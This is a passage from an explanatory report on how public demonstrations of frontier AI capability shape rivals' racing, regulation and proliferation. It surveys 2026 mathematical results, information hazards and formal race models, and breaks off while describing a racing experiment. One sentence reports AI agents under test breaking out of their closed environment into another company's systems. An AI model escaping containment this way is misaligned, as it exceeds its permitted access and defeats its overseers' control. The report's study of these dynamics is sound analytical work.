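# How public demonstrations of AI capability affect rivals, regulators and proliferation

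## What a capability demonstration shows, and to whom

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its AI systems had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the system proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can reach unbounded speeds in finite time. OpenAI published the proof but did not release the model that found it.

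A capability demonstration is a public act or disclosure that gives outsiders credible evidence that an AI system can do something, whether or not the developer releases the system. Competitors, investors and governments learn from demonstrations and may act on them. A rival may hurry its own work, a ministry may write a rule, and the ability may reach people who did not have it before (proliferation). It is hard to establish how much of this the demonstration causes and how much would have happened anyway. It is also unclear whether presenting a demonstration as peaceful, scientific, recreational or defensive (benign framing) changes anyone's response.

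Most of the AI cases come from the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date and their developers. In 2026 those developers include OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Google and Meta.

### Forms of demonstration

The most familiar form of demonstration is a product release, which lets outsiders try the system themselves. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced new models or features within days of each other (Rediff, *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" on its own scale for hacking ability.

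Developers often publish benchmark results when they release a model. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Such scores allow models to be compared, but a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore ran another test internally, designed to avoid that problem. Rediff reported that Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test.

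In a staged contest, someone other than the developer sets the problems. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı*. The company had no plans to release the model for months. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians went further with First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains an internal model's attempts at all ten. Independent problem-setters don't rule out error when only experts can mark the answers. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

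Developers also publish results from models they withhold. Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI had already published its own results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's "turn to flex" and pointed out that the company gave a cost per solved problem but didn't say on how many problems it had spent the same amount and failed.

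The remaining two forms are less deliberate. First, a private briefing can become public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* recounts how an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the company had briefed the US government on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic was withholding from general release. Second, an accident can reveal an ability. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of the timing and framing of such a demonstration when agents it was testing broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) recalls the incident.

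Rumour and staff testimony do not meet the definition of a capability demonstration. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their internal models. Outsiders can infer that something worries the staff, but they get no checkable evidence of a particular ability.

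Outsiders can check some claims about a demonstration more easily than others. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every logical step. By the next day the non-profit that develops Lean had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But such a check doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, and Alpöge himself had steered the research towards a promising approach. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, it said nearly all of them were the product of one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others could run the model, according to Engadget's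 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### Feasibility, method, artefact and position

An outsider can gain four separate things from a demonstration. The first is the knowledge that the feat is possible (an existence proof), and the second is how the developer did it. The third is the working artefact itself, which for an AI model means its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Customers who reach a model through a website can use it but don't possess it, and the developer can cut them off, though they may keep its answers and train another model on them (distillation). The fourth is whether the developer is ahead of others, and by roughly how much.

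OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement revealed that the capability was feasible and where OpenAI stood, but the company withheld the model itself and most other information. Anyone competent could check the proof, so feasibility was clear. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had only just been released, and said that training had begun on 28 August and was still under way. Rivals could conclude that OpenAI's best product was already behind its best model.

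OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about how it organised the work. Staff gave groups of AI agents different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve an easier question, in which the fluid has no viscosity. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and passed useful insights between groups. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first launch. The Navier–Stokes work used some 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text). Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

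A rival can use all of this, if only to estimate roughly what the feat required. But OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model, and a competitor with a weaker model could copy the arrangement of agents exactly and still fail. The published proof explains how a fluid breaks down, so it does not help a rival build a system that finds such proofs.

The October manuscripts followed the same pattern. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI published estimates of computing and the number of problems posed, roughly 4,000, but did not name the model or release the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

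How much people learn from a capability demonstration depends on what they believed beforehand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* records that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050, and that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. (The Millennium problems are seven questions, including Navier–Stokes and Riemann, that each carry a million-dollar prize.) People with those expectations learned a lot from the November proof, but a rival laboratory with a comparable model in training may have learned much less.

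Outsiders are probably least reliable at judging from a demonstration where a developer stands relative to its competitors. The developer chooses what to show, so a demonstration establishes a minimum for its own abilities but provides no evidence about a competitor that has not disclosed its own.

### Rivals, governments and users

Rivals and their investors can do more than other audiences with very little information. A frontier developer already has staff, hardware and a model, so news that a feat is possible may be enough for it to redirect computing power, try the same problem or bring a release forward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Navier–Stokes effort began after rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Axios quoted him as writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

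Whether a rival should hurry depends on how valuable it is to be first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of moving first: secrets and patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce talent and hardware. It also lists advantages of coming second, including the chance to use the leader's research without paying for it and a clearer view of the market and regulations. The paper leaves open which set of advantages is larger in AI. If coming second is better, a demonstration gives a rival reason to wait and copy.

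Investors care mainly about position, so people are suspicious of the timing of demonstrations. The Riemann proof appeared in the week of Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said he could not bear to wait longer. Anthropic declined to comment. The timing is weak evidence that anyone meant the proof for shareholders.

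Governments seldom build frontier models, but unlike companies, they can demand information, require tests before release, restrict exports or fund a national programme. For these decisions, whether a capability is feasible and who is ahead matter more than how it was achieved. Officials who want more detail than the public announcement gives must usually ask the developer.

Unlike rivals, few would-be users or misusers can train a frontier model, so knowing that a capability exists gets them little until somebody sells access, publishes the weights or has them stolen. But a demonstration can give them a reason to push harder on systems they can already use, which sometimes have the same ability. Days before OpenAI's October release, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through the ordinary chat window, as ETV Bharat noted.

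### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a faked or inflated demonstration is not an information hazard in his sense, even if rivals react to it in the same way.

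Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the kind of information shared. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Published weights or a full training recipe would belong in this category. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. In Bostrom's example, merely demonstrating that an atomic bomb is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will try to build one and succeed. An existence proof carries this risk, which Bostrom ties to a "suitably prepared developer" who can work out the details. That description fits a rival laboratory much better than a lone criminal.

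An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, and anything that singles out the potent ones shortens the search. Even defensive work can do this. Bostrom notes that a public effort to defend against viral attack may suggest to an adversary that viruses are a promising weapon. Secrecy does not reliably help either, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A company that announces it is withholding a model because the model is dangerous runs both risks.

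Signalling hazards arise because an act can reveal a hidden quality of the person who performs it. Bostrom's examples concern reputation, such as serious academics avoiding a subject because it attracts cranks. Applying the idea to a developer's technical lead stretches it somewhat, but it fits, because OpenAI's production of the Navier–Stokes proof revealed something about the company as well as about fluids. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have a theory of when states choose to conceal or reveal such military strengths.

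Bostrom also gives a reason why a leader might hold back even when it could stay ahead. If no country can keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level, introducing new generations faster brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the lead. The argument depends on how fast secrets leak, which Bostrom does not estimate. His paper is a catalogue of possible harms, and he says he does not try to judge how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

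### The missing counterfactual

A rival that matches a demonstrated capability soon afterwards had often done most of the work before the demonstration, so the timing alone does not show that the demonstration caused the match. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* records that Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, one day after Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview, which is too little time to build a frontier model. Within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. That interval also suggests that the work was long under way, although the Mythos announcement could have affected when and on what terms OpenAI released the model.

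Let D be the date of a demonstration and R the date a rival reaches the same capability. Outsiders can often measure the catch-up time, R − D. The effect of the demonstration is N − R, where N is the date the rival would have reached the capability without the demonstration. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because nobody observes N.

One of the two intervals can be long when the other is short. A rival that was already two months from finishing has a catch-up time of two months, but the demonstration may have had no effect on it. A rival that takes two years, but would otherwise have taken five, has a long catch-up time even though the demonstration saved it three years. Fast imitation is therefore weak evidence of influence. For a developer deciding what to do, N is often the wrong comparison, because the realistic alternative to showing a result today is showing it later. The relevant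 comparison is then the date the rival would have succeeded if the demonstration had come, say, six months later.

The Navier–Stokes case offers unusually good evidence on this point but does not settle it. OpenAI named two causes for its effort: rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and a jump in the performance of its own model. The model was in training before the rumours arrived, and the company already routinely tested models on open research problems. The rumours therefore seem to have changed the target and the date, perhaps by weeks, but not OpenAI's underlying ability. They were also wrong, at least about Navier–Stokes, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had at that point solved only a related problem for fluids without viscosity. Rivals can hear about a leading developer's work even when it announces nothing,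 and here a mistaken rumour, with no demonstration behind it, was enough to set off an effort costing millions of dollars.

Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI also used what it had learned of the pair's work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before publication, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If something like this happened, part of OpenAI's progress did not come from the rumour, and the rumour's effect is even harder to isolate.

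The Riemann proof also had a parallel in a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. According to Understanding AI, Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and a colleague announced it hours after Alpöge's post. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November. The post cannot have prompted Masullo's work, but it may well have prompted the announcement, since the draft was unfinished.

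Dated internal records from the rival would be the most direct evidence about N. A training run or budget that predates the demonstration is evidence against causation, while an abrupt change of plan just after it is evidence for causation. Companies rarely publish such records, and executives may describe their motives to suit themselves. Altman's admission about the rumours is easier to believe because it did not help OpenAI in a dispute over credit. Forecasts of the rival's progress made before the demonstration can serve as an estimate of N if the forecasters were reliable.

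Leaks also offer a way to study how competitors react to news of a capability, though there are few to study. A developer may time an announcement in response to its competitors' progress, but the date of a leak has little to do with that progress, so a change in competitors' behaviour straight after a leak is better evidence that the news caused it. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in an unsecured store, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Digital Watch reports that the company brought its official announcement forward as a result.

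Experimenters can do better on this point by randomly choosing which participants learn of a rival's success, but their participants are not running companies or states. Theorists can calculate both dates, R and N, in a formal model because they specify the rule competitors use to make decisions, so the difference between the dates is only as reliable as that rule.

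## Formal models of how rivals react to revealed progress

A race model is a formal model in which competitors trade off safety against speed or relative position. The theorist specifies what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. The theorist can also change what the competitors know while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with real laboratories. Published models give different results on whether revealed progress makes a race more dangerous, mostly because a few of their assumptions differ.

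### Capability, safety and three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, which it cannot change. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

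A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a reckless team can beat a more skilled one when µ is small.

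The paper compares three states of knowledge. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their staff and budgets but not how hard the problem was. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, every team knows everyone's.

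For two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give an average risk of disaster of 0 with no information, 1/3 with private information and 5/12 with public information.

A team that knows nothing has a 50% chance of winning. If it reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, but it runs an extra risk of ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At complete safety the gain and the loss cancel, so neither team reduces its safety.

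When teams' capabilities are private information, a strong team takes more care and a weak one takes more risk. In this example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. If the rival follows that rule, its score is also half its capability, and that score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team with capability c that chooses safety s then wins with probability c − s and, having won, succeeds with probability s. It maximises s(c − s) by choosing s = c/2, which is the same rule.

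With public information, the leader knows exactly whom it has to beat. At e = 1, the laggard has nothing to lose and would abandon every precaution if that could win the race. The leader therefore has to keep its score at least as high as the laggard's entire capability, so its safety level can be no higher than the gap between their capabilities. A gap of 1 or more allows complete safety.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster when each knows only its own | Risk once both are public |
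|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

The team with a capability of 1.6 wins in every case. In the first row, publication makes it work faster and less carefully, cutting its safety from 0.8 to 0.2 and raising its score from 0.8 to 1.4. In the last row, the team learns that it can slow down and take more care.

With these settings, publication raises the risk when the laggard has more than half the leader's capability and lowers it when the laggard has less. Each case covers half of all possible pairings, but publication still raises the average risk because safety cannot exceed 1. A leader with a narrow gap can give up nearly all its precautions, while a leader with a gap of 1.5 is no safer than one with a gap of 1. If no team's capability could exceed 1, the average risk would be the same whether information was private or public.

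Armstrong and colleagues explain why private information is generally safer than public information. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, danger requires only that the top two teams be close in skill. As the importance of skill (µ) rises, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. However, public information can be safer than private when both µ and enmity are low. Having no information is always safest.

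A real demonstration reveals less than the public condition does, because it shows only a minimum for one developer's capability. But it can also teach a rival that its own approach will probably work, if the demonstration used similar methods. In the model this resembles the step from no information to private information, which raises the average risk from 0 to 1/3. Learning who is ahead adds only another 1/12. On this reading, proof that an approach works could add more risk to a race than news of who is leading.

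The model has no variable for how a developer presents its results. A peaceful or scientific presentation could matter only if it persuaded rivals to care less about losing, which would lower enmity (e). If e were 0.5 instead of 1, the risk after publication for the pair at 1.6 and 1.4 would be 60% instead of 80%. But that pair would have run no risk with private information, so publication would still raise its risk from zero to 60%.

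### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong's team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model, with two states as the players, but allow luck to overturn a lead. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

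The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has an even chance whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the model becomes Armstrong's.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects here. Some rivals discover that they are far apart, and the laggard sees little point in taking risks to catch up. Others discover that they are close and cut their precautions to get ahead. In the paper's simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is below about 6, so public information is safer than private information. Above that, public information is more dangerous. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information at every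 level of decisiveness.

Luck discourages risk-taking faster when capabilities are public than when they are private. When close rivals can see each other's capabilities, the danger comes from knowing that a small gain in performance will decide the race. Once luck can overturn a small lead, cutting safety does little to improve either side's chances, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind. A moderate amount of luck hardly discourages them, and it lets them win more often.

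The sign of the effect therefore depends on m, and nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low for a novel technology and high for one that improves on an existing technology. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries went on publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily and gave less weight to safety. The example fits their prediction, but a government would also spend more on a weapon because it had become more likely to work.

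Today's AI developers improve on a known recipe, which suggests a fairly high m, but they do not know in advance which research ideas will work, and no single milestone decides the outcome. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that leading AI laboratories had regularly published their capabilities and continued to invest in safety, contrary to Armstrong's prediction. This is weak evidence for a low m, because laboratories that felt little enmity, or thought a disaster unlikely whatever they did, would have behaved the same way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

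Two further results complicate the idea that a wide gap is reassuring. First, Armstrong assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laggard may also run dangerous tests. The 0.4 team in the table above is harmless only because it cannot win and, under that assumption, cannot do damage by losing. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's precautions count as well, the overall risk of disaster rose, whatever the two sides knew about each other. Each side gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it has less reason to be careful. Weak competitors may become more careful because their choices matter even if they lose, but this effect is weaker. Second, they report that an earlier dynamic model by Stafford and others found that a wide gap increased risk when enmity was high.

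### Discouraging a laggard or helping it

Both of these models fix capability in advance, so a laggard can neither give up nor learn anything useful from the leader. Economists have studied the first possibility in patent races since the 1980s. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite work from 1983, 1985 and 1987 as the origin of models in which firms watch each other's progress and laggards become discouraged. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing research on contests by Kostas Bimpikis and others, note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may concede, but a proof-of-concept demonstration may also attract more competition.

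A simple inequality shows how both can be true. Suppose a laggard thinks a project is feasible with probability q, gives itself a chance w of winning if it is, values winning at V and would have to spend K. It enters if its expected gain, q × w × V, is greater than K. If q is 0.4, w is 0.5, V is 100 and K is 25, the expected gain is 20 and the laggard stays out. When the leader demonstrates that the project is feasible, q rises to 1, but w falls because the demonstration also shows that the leader is ahead. If w falls to 0.3, the expected gain is 30 and the laggard enters. If w falls to 0.2, the expected gain is still 20 and the laggard stays out, unless the leader has revealed enough of its method to bring the cost below 20.

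That last effect, a spillover, is why a leader might publish a finished result but keep the method secret, as OpenAI largely did with its Navier–Stokes proof. The leader's progress discourages a laggard only if the laggard believes that coming second is worth much less than coming first, which may not be true in AI.

### Seeing a rival stop

A rival might instead learn that the leader has stopped. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh ask what firms with such a preference would do.

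In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced firm is still developing, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. This risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

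Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Technology then does not pass a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. Consider a firm whose rival has stopped at the firm's own current level. If the firm continues alone, its profits grow at some percentage rate, but it also runs some risk per unit of time of losing everything. The ceiling is the level at which this rate of risk catches up with the rate of profit growth. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see the stop and prefer to stop too, so either firm can end the race by itself and neither has a reason to continue. There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

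Reaching the ceiling can still carry a high risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a prize that grows with technology. If they always split it evenly, both firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 under the illustrative settings, after running a 22% chance of disaster. If the split depends moderately on who is ahead, the ceiling rises to about 3.5. Both firms go all the way there in the equilibrium the paper computes, and the chance of disaster along the way is 78%.

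If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has already stopped. The delay also hurts the firm that stops first, because its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues until the news arrives. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop may also exist. When news is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and under some further conditions the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

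How quickly news must arrive to rule out the race-forever equilibrium depends on the stakes. In another of the paper's examples, that equilibrium appears only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average, although a disaster would typically arrive after one unit of racing. Firms can tolerate such slow news because a mutual stop, if they survive to reach it, is worth more than eight times as much as racing on. The example also assumes each firm is certain the other is rational.

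Armstrong and Emery-Xu model a single revelation of capability before anyone chooses how careful to be. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and move at a known speed, so neither has hidden strength to reveal, and each learns only whether the other is still moving. These are very different kinds of information, so the finding that fast information restrains a race does not contradict Armstrong's finding that information can intensify one.

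A capability demonstration mostly supplies the kind of information Armstrong considers. It shows that a developer was working until recently, but not whether it will stop. A lack of demonstrations doesn't prove that a developer has stopped, because it may be working in secret. To confirm that it has stopped, outsiders would need something like inspectors or records of computer use.

A credible promise to slow down also signals how a firm will behave. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If one firm convincingly commits to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. An announcement alone may not be convincing enough.

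### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh next drop the assumption that each firm is sure its rival is rational. A rival may now be a type that never stops, and trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. To keep the problem manageable, they start the firms at a point where both would already prefer that they both stop.

Rational firms can coordinate in two ways. They can stop together at a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. In the paper's main case, stopping together requires less trust, and three zones result:

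- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- With high trust, stopping first is worth the gamble. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the paper puts an upper limit on the probability, and the limit falls with the square of the odds.

Faster monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because its rival learns of the stop sooner and the dangerous interval is shorter. But it undermines stopping together, because each firm can cheat a little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped. When news is slow, that wait is long and dangerous. When news is faster, waiting protects a firm against a rival that never stops, at little risk, but neither firm stops if both wait for confirmation.

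In the paper's numerical example, the odds of rationality are 0.09, so each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being rational.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Can the firms stop together? | Is it worth stopping first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Yes | No | Rational firms may stop at once, or nobody stops |
| 1.0 | No | No | Nobody ever stops |
| 0.5 | No | Yes | One firm can stop and a rational rival will follow |

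The first change comes when the average delay falls below about 2.3, and the second when it falls below about 0.56. Between those values, better monitoring has made matters strictly worse. The improvement just past the second threshold is modest, since at a delay of 0.5 the probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 90% under the paper's limit. In this example, no amount of monitoring prevents a race to disaster when the odds are below about 0.05.

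The payoffs behind these figures are arbitrary, so the figures don't indicate calendar time or realistic levels of trust. But the mechanism applies wherever firms intend to stop at the same moment, each suspects the other, and each loses little by waiting for proof.

### A lag between internal and public capability

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model. The paper appeared in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In this model, firms now choose a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, so they can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is a risk of disaster only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety research has reached, and that risk may grow with the gap.

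The two most important patterns of behaviour are racing at full speed and pacing, which means keeping level with safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and h a summary measure of the risk that racing brings. Assume that firms respond only to the current state of the race. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible. If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

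So far the firms can see each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company keeps each new model internal for a fixed lag before release, and that only released models earn profits, create risk or become visible to the rival. A firm can therefore secretly return to full speed for the whole lag before its rival finds out. By then it leads by the lag multiplied by 1 − g, and the rival cannot close that gap even by racing from then on.

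At low risk, pacing cannot be sustained, however short the lag. At intermediate risk, it can be sustained only up to a maximum lag. At high risk, it can be sustained however long the lag, because the danger of racing ahead outweighs the extra profit even if the rival never responds. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, the intermediate range runs from a risk of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. The paper's payoff formula then gives a maximum lag of about 0.27 units of time at a risk of 0.75 and about 0.61 at a risk of 0.9. Shortening the lag can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at any lag.

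This gives demonstrations of unreleased models a possible benefit that is missing from Armstrong's model. When OpenAI revealed that an unfinished system had outdone its newest product, rivals learned about its internal progress sooner than they would have from a release. But the benefit depends on every firm disclosing its progress. A firm that was breaking an agreement to slow down would demonstrate nothing, and its silence would look like compliance. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the companies host embedded evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of AI models.

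### More players, uncertain risks and false signals

Most of these results concern two players who differ only in capability, if at all, whereas frontier AI has at least four serious developers and two rival governments with an interest in the outcome. In Armstrong's model, adding teams usually increases the risk. With no information, e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60%. The exception is under private information when skill matters a lot, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak enough to gamble. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that having more firms makes the race riskier. According to UChicago News, firms in their model may continue even when the expected value of reaching the goal has become negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

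The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms if everyone sees immediately when a firm stops. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that it may not hold if the second-placed firm adds to the danger, because one firm's exit would then make the race safer for the remaining firms and might encourage them to go further.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a state that minds disasters less than its opponent does, a trait they associate with autocracies. In their model, this state cuts safety, and the more careful state responds by cutting its own. A demonstration by a developer with a reputation for recklessness could therefore lead rivals to cut more corners than the same demonstration by a cautious developer would, though no model here tests that directly.

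The players in all these models also know how dangerous the technology is. In Armstrong's model they know the exact probability of disaster at each level of safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's they know the rate of risk at each level of technology. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. Such beliefs affect the ceiling, which in the prize-sharing example would rise from about 3.5 to 5.2 if both firms thought the risk was half as large at every level. The models don't cover firms that disagree with each other, but a firm that sees little danger has little reason to stop when its rival does.

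A demonstration can change these beliefs. If it persuades both firms that a disaster is more likely than they had thought, it could move them from the region where they can only race to one where they can pace, regardless of who is ahead. But this effect depends on whether the danger persists after everyone stops. If it does, Fudenberg and Koh find that a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. In that case, the prospect of the risk growing is what restrains them.

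Finally, every signal in these models is true. Suppose the team with a capability of 1.6 in Armstrong's example faces a rival at 0.4 but wrongly believes the rival is at 1.5. It will cut its safety to 0.1, and the risk of disaster will be 90% instead of 0. A bluff by the weaker side can therefore be as dangerous as real parity. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to Soviet boasts about intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give up the race, but American planners believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, when they discovered their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

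The models also impose disclosure on the players, whereas real developers choose it. In Armstrong's example, with e = 1, the leader's expected payoff equals its level of safety. Publishing both capabilities therefore cuts that payoff from 0.8 to 0.2 when the rival is close behind and raises it to 1 when the rival is far behind. A leader would welcome publication if it knew it was well ahead and avoid it if it suspected a close race. If developers reasoned this way, voluntary demonstrations would come disproportionately from races where disclosure does little harm, and the average over all pairings would overstate the danger. But developers also demonstrate capabilities to attract customers, investors and staff, whom the models leave out.

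## Experiments and simulation games on falling behind

Experimenters can put people in a race and watch what those who fall behind do, rather than assume a rule for how competitors decide. In earlier tournament experiments, people often gambled more when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect varied with the details. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people run a repeated race in which moving faster built up risk.

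### A paid race between two players

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

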